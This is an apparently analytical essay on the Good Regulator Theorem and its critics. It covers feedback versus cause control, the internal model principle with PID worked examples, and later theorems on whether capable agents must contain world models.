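One of those premises is that the regulator has perfect knowledge of S. John Wentworth pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper sets up a problem in which the regulator must act on whatever information reaches it, but the proof lets it choose its actions separately for every value of S. It can do that only if it can tell all those values apart. The original theorem therefore does not cover the example in Harwood's LessWrong post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, where the system's state is a string of ten bits and the regulator can see only five of them.

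The conclusion can be false for a regulator with imperfect information. Suppose the building's sensor misreads one mild day in ten as cold. The best policy is still to heat whenever the sensor reads "cold", so the regulator heats on some mild days and not on others. Its action is not a function of the weather, yet no regulator with the same sensor could achieve a lower entropy.

Wentworth's other main criticism is that perfect information makes the conclusion empty. If the regulator receives S directly, it could be the identity function, which returns S unchanged. This would count as a model by the theorem's definition, even though the regulator only copies its input.

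The definition means a little more if the regulator has to infer S from other data that fully determine it. It then takes the same actions as a device that first reconstructs S and then acts on the result. Wentworth stresses that the real regulator need not reconstruct anything, so the model is again only implicit.

### A thermostat senses the outcome

Kennaway has said that the paper's terms don't seem to fit any control system, and that the hunter example doesn't help. The hunter fires once and cannot correct the shot, whereas a thermostat keeps correcting the temperature.

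The sharpest version of this objection came in a LessWrong discussion of an explanation that used a thermostat to illustrate the theorem. In the explanation, S was the outside temperature, R was the thermostat's response to measuring it, and Z was the room temperature. Kennaway replied that an ordinary thermostat measures Z, not S. No causal arrow therefore runs from S to R, so the theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat or to any other controller that senses the variable it controls.

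Another commenter imagined a thermostat that really would fit the illustration. It would sense only outdoor conditions and use a good model of the house to set how long the heating runs. Kennaway answered that it would need data on the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the number of people in the room and the temperature of the adjoining rooms. The owner would need an indoor thermometer anyway, to calibrate the model.

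The main reply to Kennaway was that one can unroll a feedback loop in time. The theorem's causal diagram does not allow loops, and a thermostat and its room form one, since each affects the other. If time is divided into steps, the temperature at one step affects the thermostat at the next, which affects the temperature after that, so no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

Kennaway objected that a room thermostat has no time step, and that in more complicated systems the apparent causal relations can depend on the step one chooses. The unrolled diagram also needs a separate node for every moment, so one can reason about it only by using the fact that it repeats, which Kennaway considered the same as reasoning about the loop. The commenter replied that sampling loses nothing if it is fast enough.

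Describing a feedback loop as a series of time steps doesn't bring the thermostat under the theorem, because the regulator R still gets its input from an earlier outcome Z and not from the present state of the system S. The commenter is right that a loop can be described in steps, and Kennaway acknowledged that modern autopilots sample their sensors many times a second.

Suppose the controlled variable p changes at each step to p + o + d, where o is the controller's output and the disturbance d is +1 or −1, decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. The reference is 20. A proportional controller with a gain of 1 outputs 20 − p, so the next value of p is 20 + d, which is either 19 or 21, and the entropy is 1 bit. No controller that senses only p can do better, because p carries no information about the next toss. A regulator that sensed the toss in advance could cancel the disturbance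 and hold p at exactly 20, with zero entropy. The theorem concerns only regulators that reach the lowest entropy possible under any conditional distribution p(R|S), so it covers the regulator that senses the toss but not the feedback controller.

The key step of the proof fails if the controller is compared only with others that sense p alone. S must then include both p and d, since the outcome depends on both. The proof changes the action in a single state, such as p = 19 with d = +1, and leaves every other action as it was. A feedback controller cannot do this, because at p = 19 it must act the same way whichever side the coin lands on. If its output there changes from +1 to 0, p goes to 20 or 18, depending on the toss. If p is equally likely to start at 19 or 21, the outcomes 18, 19, 20 and 21 are then equally likely, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.

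The proof also keeps the probabilities of S fixed while it varies the regulator. In a feedback loop, p is part of S, and its current value depends on the controller's earlier actions. Changing the controller therefore changes the probabilities of S.

The remaining option is to let S be the controller's sensor reading. The theorem would then imply only that the controller need not act at random. The rule o = c(r − p) already doesn't, since it gives one output for each reading. Wentworth also remarked that the theorem is trivial for feedback control.

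### Error control in the 1970 paper

Conant and Ashby believed that their paper covered feedback control, which they called error-controlled regulation, and they said so because they expected readers to think it had been left out. The distinction between error-controlled regulators and cause-controlled ones, which sense the source of a disturbance, comes from Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969). It describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in their input. Cause-controlled regulators are free of some of their limitations. A fresh coin toss at every step gives the controller in the example no constraint to exploit, so it can't get below 1 bit.

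The 1970 paper calls error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error has to occur before the regulator can act. It gives the example of a cow, whose brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. This centre can act only after the blood has cooled. But if an experimenter records the temperature in the brain while driving ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature rises with no fall beforehand, because the skin has already sensed the cold. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more general form of the argument, that a completely successful error-controlled regulator would keep the error at zero and so eliminate the only information that could make it successful.

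This argument rules out perfect feedback control against a changing disturbance, but it doesn't rule out very good control, which Kennaway's simulated controller achieved. Cause control is also perfect only if its measurements are perfect. The cow uses both feedback and cause control.

Conant and Ashby then restrict the discussion to cause control, adding that much of it will still be true of error control. After the proof, however, they write that the theorem applies equally well to both. Whether it does depends on the arrows in their diagram of error control. They write that the regulator there receives information about the disturbance "after a coding through S", and that its actions are mapped versions of the events in S. So the arrow into R comes from S, whereas in a thermostat it comes from Z. They also mention no arrow from R back to S, so this is not a feedback loop.

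A regulator connected in this way receives all the relevant information before the outcome occurs. If it has a suitable action for every state, it can keep Z constant. But the same paper holds that error control always leaves some variation in Z. That is true of the cow's reflex, which acts only after the blood has cooled, but not of the arrangement in the diagram. The theorem holds for the regulator in the diagram, which is connected differently from a thermostat.

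### Behaving like a model without containing one

Kennaway is therefore right about the scope of the theorem. Even so, a feedback controller can come very close to being a model in the 1970 sense. In the continuous plant, where dp/dt = k·o + d, the output settles at −d/k for any constant disturbance. If S is the disturbance and R is the settled output, then R is a one-to-one function of S, which is more than the theorem requires. With k = 1, disturbances of −5, 0 and 5 give outputs of 5, 0 and −5. Anyone who knew k could work out the disturbance from the output.

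The match holds only once the loop has settled. With a gain of 10, if d jumps from 0 to 5, the output reaches about −3.2 after a tenth of a second and −4.97 after half a second. Before then, the same disturbance occurs with many different outputs.

A purely proportional controller is also not optimal by the paper's measure. For the same three disturbances, p settles at 19.5, 20 and 20.5. If the disturbances are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. Raising the gain to 100 brings every value to within 0.05 of the reference, but the entropy is still 1.58 bits, because entropy does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Adding an integral term removes the remaining error, so p settles at 20 every time and the entropy of the settled value is zero. The output is still −d/k. Once settled, this controller fully meets the theorem's definition of a model.

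Yet the controller has no sensor for d, no stored value of k and no part that calculates −d/k. The running total in its integral term does come to track the disturbance, but only in the way a bimetallic strip tracks temperature. The controller's output matches −d/k because p can stay constant in this plant only if k·o cancels d. Anything that keeps p constant must output −d/k, including a person who watches the thermometer and adjusts the heating by hand. This is true whether or not the regulator contains a model, so an output of −d/k is not evidence that it contains one.

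## Later theorems that tie regulation to models

The 1970 theorem does not cover feedback controllers, but several later results come closer. The oldest concerns the integral term of a PID controller. If I is the running total of past errors and g sets how fast it builds up, a proportional controller with an integral term obeys

o = c(r − p) + I

dI/dt = g(r − p)

The plant is still dp/dt = k·o + d. Once the system settles, the integral I is constant, so p must equal r. The proportional term is then zero, so the integral term alone must supply the output −d/k.

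With k = 1, c = 10, g = 25 and r = 20, a jump in d from 0 to 5 produces an error p − r of 5t·e^(−5t). The error peaks at about 0.37 after 0.2 seconds and falls to 0.03 after one second, whereas the proportional controller alone leaves a permanent error of 0.5. The integral settles at −5. If k doubles, it settles at −2.5, and the error still goes to zero.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists explain this with the internal model principle, a family of results that includes those in *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976). An earlier paper, *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, gives the conditions for a linear controller to keep a variable exactly on target even when the system's parameters change slightly. The controller must sense the regulated variable, which is Kennaway's point about the limits of cause control,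 and the feedback loop must contain a model of the dynamics of the reference and disturbance signals.

"Model" here means something that can generate signals of the same class as the disturbance. A constant disturbance d obeys dd/dt = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator's state I obeys the same equation, dI/dt = 0, so it can hold any constant value. Feedback determines which value it holds.

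One integrator is not enough for other kinds of disturbance. If d rises by one unit a second, the controller above settles 0.04 units off target, and it needs a second integrator to remove the error. If d = 5 sin(5t), p swings by 0.5 on either side of the reference. To stop the swing, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency, driven by the error.

Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that one can split a robust controller into a part that contains the internal model and a part that stabilises the loop. In this example, the integral term is the model and the proportional term stabilises the loop. Without the proportional term, p would swing around the reference indefinitely.

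The integrator is the best evidence against Kennaway's view that PID controllers contain no model. Its equation matches the disturbance's, and the error disappears because of that match. It also differs from a bimetallic strip, which stays bent only while the temperature bends it. If the sensor got stuck at exactly 20, the integrator would still hold −5, and the controller would keep cancelling a disturbance of 5.

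Still, this is about as simple as a model can be. Kennaway's definition requires more than one signal, and the integrator has only one, related only to its own past. An oscillator has two signals, which relate to each other as a sinusoidal disturbance relates to its rate of change. If a designer included the oscillator because of that relation, it is a model by Kennaway's definition. The integrator is the simplest member of the same family, so the unqualified claim that PID controllers contain no model seems too strong. But the integrator models the disturbance, not the plant. Nothing in it corresponds to k, so it is not evidence that a controller needs a model of what it controls.

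The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. A purely proportional controller leaves an error under a constant disturbance, and an on-off thermostat keeps cycling, so neither has to contain an internal model. Both can still regulate well enough for practical use.

More abstract versions of the principle drop the linear equations, but they exclude the thermostat for another reason. They assume that the plant doesn't influence the controller while the system is on target. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that this assumption fails for a controller that must react to noise to stay within a margin of error. It fails for a thermostat even without noise, because keeping a room between 20 and 21 degrees requires the thermostat to switch in response to the room's temperature.

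In these versions, a model is a mapping from the states of one system to the states of another that stays correct as both systems change. Baltieri and colleagues note that this mapping is part of a theorist's description of the systems, not a mechanism inside the controller. They also find it hard to motivate one of the usual assumptions, that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system once regulation succeeds. The controller with the integral term does satisfy this assumption, because each constant d goes with one value of p and one value of I.

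### Thobani's triviality argument

In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), Wonham developed a version of the principle that uses only sets and functions. Under its definition, a controller has a model if its next state depends only on its present state and its states are a one-to-one function of the environment's states. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that this definition, like Conant and Ashby's, is too permissive to prove that anything needs a model.

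Thobani's first counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually levels out, with the spring as the controller and the ground as the environment. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states are a one-to-one function of the ground's. Because the ground levels out according to a fixed rule, the spring's length follows a fixed rule too. The spring therefore meets the definition, although it predicts nothing and carries information about the ground only while the ground pushes on it.

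One could exclude the spring by requiring the controller to be causally cut off from the environment once regulation is perfect, but Thobani's second counterexample still works under that requirement. Suppose that high and low waves alternate on a beach. The first wave either throws a rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and the rock stays there. The rock's radioactive decay acts as a clock, which together with the rock's position determines the height of the current wave. One can therefore sort the rock's states into those that occur with high waves and those that occur with low waves. The sorted states alternate in step with the waves, so the rock counts as having a model of them.

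Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that the system, or someone using it, can act on. This is a good reply to anyone who cites the principle as proof that brains need models. It is a weaker argument against the claim that an integrator is a model, because the integrator keeps its value without input and the controller acts on that value. If this amounts to a prediction, it is only the prediction that the disturbance will stay the same. The rock also regulates nothing, so it is not a counterexample to the linear version of the principle.

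### Memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth, who criticized the 1970 theorem, also proved a stronger one about what a regulator must store. In this theorem, the regulator first receives data, X, about the state of the system, S, and keeps only a summary, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and must choose an action using only M and Y.

The theorem assumes that the regulator achieves the highest possible expected utility and that M contains no more information than this requires. It also assumes that whenever two values of X would lead a Bayesian reasoner to different beliefs about S, at least one possible task has a different best action under those beliefs. Under these assumptions, M matches the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities the reasoner would assign to the states of S after seeing X.

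For example, suppose a gardener makes one observation in the evening and has to act in the morning. A clear sky or a falling thermometer means a 90 per cent chance of frost, thin cloud means 50 per cent, and thick cloud 10 per cent. In the morning, the gardener learns whether the job is to cover the plants, which is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 30 per cent, or to light a stove, which is worthwhile above 70 per cent.

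The gardener must remember which of the three posterior probabilities applies, because confusing 90 per cent with 50 would lead to a mistake about the stove, and confusing 50 with 10 would lead to a mistake about the plants. The gardener need not remember whether the 90 per cent came from the sky or the thermometer, because the best actions are the same either way. The smallest sufficient memory therefore has three values, one for each posterior. If covering the plants were the only possible job, two values would be enough, and the memory would no longer distinguish all three posteriors.

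Unlike the 1970 theorem, this theorem concerns something inside the regulator. But the match is only one-to-one, so three arbitrary labels would serve as well as the numbers 90, 50 and 10, and no one could tell what the labels meant without seeing how the gardener used them.

The requirement for a model does not apply to a thermostat, because a thermostat does not have to store information for an unknown later task. Its owner may change the task by turning the dial, but the thermostat can then read the temperature again. Its only memory is whether the heating is on.

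A PID controller is closer to what the theorem describes. Its integral carries past information forward, and a settled value of −d/k remains useful when the driver of a car chooses a new speed. Different constant disturbances leave different values in the integral, much as the theorem suggests. But the theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes an optimal regulator that receives its data in two rounds and acts once.

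### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues does cover the thermostat. It requires neither optimality nor perfect information. A controller counts as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps the situation within a chosen set of good states forever. The theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

Virgo and colleagues illustrate a set of good states with a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. To apply the definition, suppose temperatures are whole numbers and the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat has two states, on and off. After each step it reads the temperature, switches on at 20 or below, switches off at 24 or above, and otherwise stays as it is.

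The next step is to find a *regulating set*, a set of good combinations of thermostat state and temperature that the system never leaves. The largest such set pairs "on" with temperatures from 19 to 24 and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 25. It excludes "on" at 25, because the room would reach 26 on the next step, and "off" at 19, because the room would fall to 18.

An observer can read this set as a list of beliefs. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is between 19 and 24, and when it is off, between 20 and 25. These beliefs must change as a reasoner's would, except that the reasoner may forget things. Suppose the heating is on. A reasoner who knew how the heating worked would expect the next temperature to be between 20 and 25. If the sensor then reads 22, the reasoner knows the temperature exactly, but the thermostat stays on, so the belief attributed to it is still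 "between 19 and 24", which is consistent with the reading. If the sensor reads 24, the thermostat switches off and its belief becomes "between 20 and 25", which is also consistent with the reading.

The same check works for every other reading, and the attributed beliefs always imply that the room is within the good range. The thermostat therefore has a model by this definition, and the theorem shows that every good regulator has one.

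But the observer supplies almost all of this model. The rule that heating warms the room by one degree is in the reasoner's calculation but not in the thermostat. The observer also chooses the regulating set. The narrower beliefs "between 20 and 23" when on and "between 21 and 24" when off would fit the thermostat equally well, because the system never leaves that set either. And if the same thermostat also works in a well-insulated house that doesn't cool when the heating is off, the theorem lets an observer attribute a model of that house to the thermostat too.

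Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model is part of a stance an observer takes towards a system, although real patterns in the system's behaviour make the stance possible. At one extreme they place a doorstop, which qualifies as a good regulator with a model even though it has only one state and the belief attributed to it never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. The thermostat, with its two very vague beliefs, is much nearer to the doorstop.

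The theorem also covers a digital PID controller that keeps a car's speed within a band, if the car and the road behave deterministically. The controller's integral can take many values, so an observer can attribute much more specific beliefs to the controller. Baltieri and colleagues prove a related result, that if a system satisfies the internal model principle, an observer can interpret its settled controller as a reasoner that tracks a changing world but learns nothing from its input. The observer would interpret the integral controller as holding a fixed belief about the disturbance, since an error of zero is no reason to revise that belief.

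These theorems don't contradict Kennaway, whose claim was about parts inside the controller. They make the idea of an implicit model precise, but a system can so easily qualify as having one that this explains little about how a thermostat works.

### Agents that face changed conditions or many goals

Two other results show that agents with much greater abilities must have much richer models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must choose well after its environment changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. To make good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

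They prove that if an agent makes optimal choices under a very large set of such changes, one can use those choices to reconstruct a causal model of everything in the environment that affects its success. The model is a graph of what causes what, with the associated probabilities. If the choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the conditions.

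The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes every feedback controller. Richens and Everitt say this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect that they could remove it.

An extended theorem would have to account for feedback, which lets one fixed rule cope with many changes. The integral controller removes the error for a wide range of values of k and for any constant d within its actuator's limits, with no separate step to detect that either has changed. But it fails if the sign of k flips, so it would not meet a requirement to handle every possible change.

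Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their agent does affect its environment, which has a finite number of states. The agent can see every state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, and goals that offer a choice of such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another.

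The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose that switching on an unreliable heater in a cold room warms the room with probability 0.7. The agent gets ten tries, and the room cools down between them. It must commit in advance either to at most r successes or to more than r. An optimal agent bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and on "at most r" when r is 7 or more. An observer who sees the switch between 6 and 7 can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With more tries, the estimate becomes more precise. In general, the error is at most

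√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, an agent that performs as well as possible on sequences of 51 subgoals reveals P to within 0.1. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate must handle sequences of 101 subgoals to guarantee the same accuracy.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

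A regulator with a single goal is exempt, because the method depends on seeing how the agent's choices change with its goal. A thermostat with a dial or a PID controller accepts different targets, but nobody can ask it to choose between two long sequences of events. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't recover any of the probabilities, even roughly, from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. Similarly, a simple feedback controller needs the sign of k but not its size.

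Even for general agents, the theorem doesn't show that the agent contains a separate part that simulates the world. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still ambiguous, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

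Work from 2026 has mostly relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see their whole environment, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires a success rate above half of the best possible. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a range of tasks, and proves that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

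*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) focuses less on behaviour and more on what is inside the agent than the earlier theorems do. In those theorems, the agent receives its goal or conditions as an explicit input, and an observer recovers the model by varying that input. Here the agent sees only its own history, so any information about which world it is in must be in its memory. As in Wentworth's theorem, the need to store a model comes from having to act well in many different situations using what the agent has kept from the past. A thermostat that does one job and can always read the temperature again has no such need.
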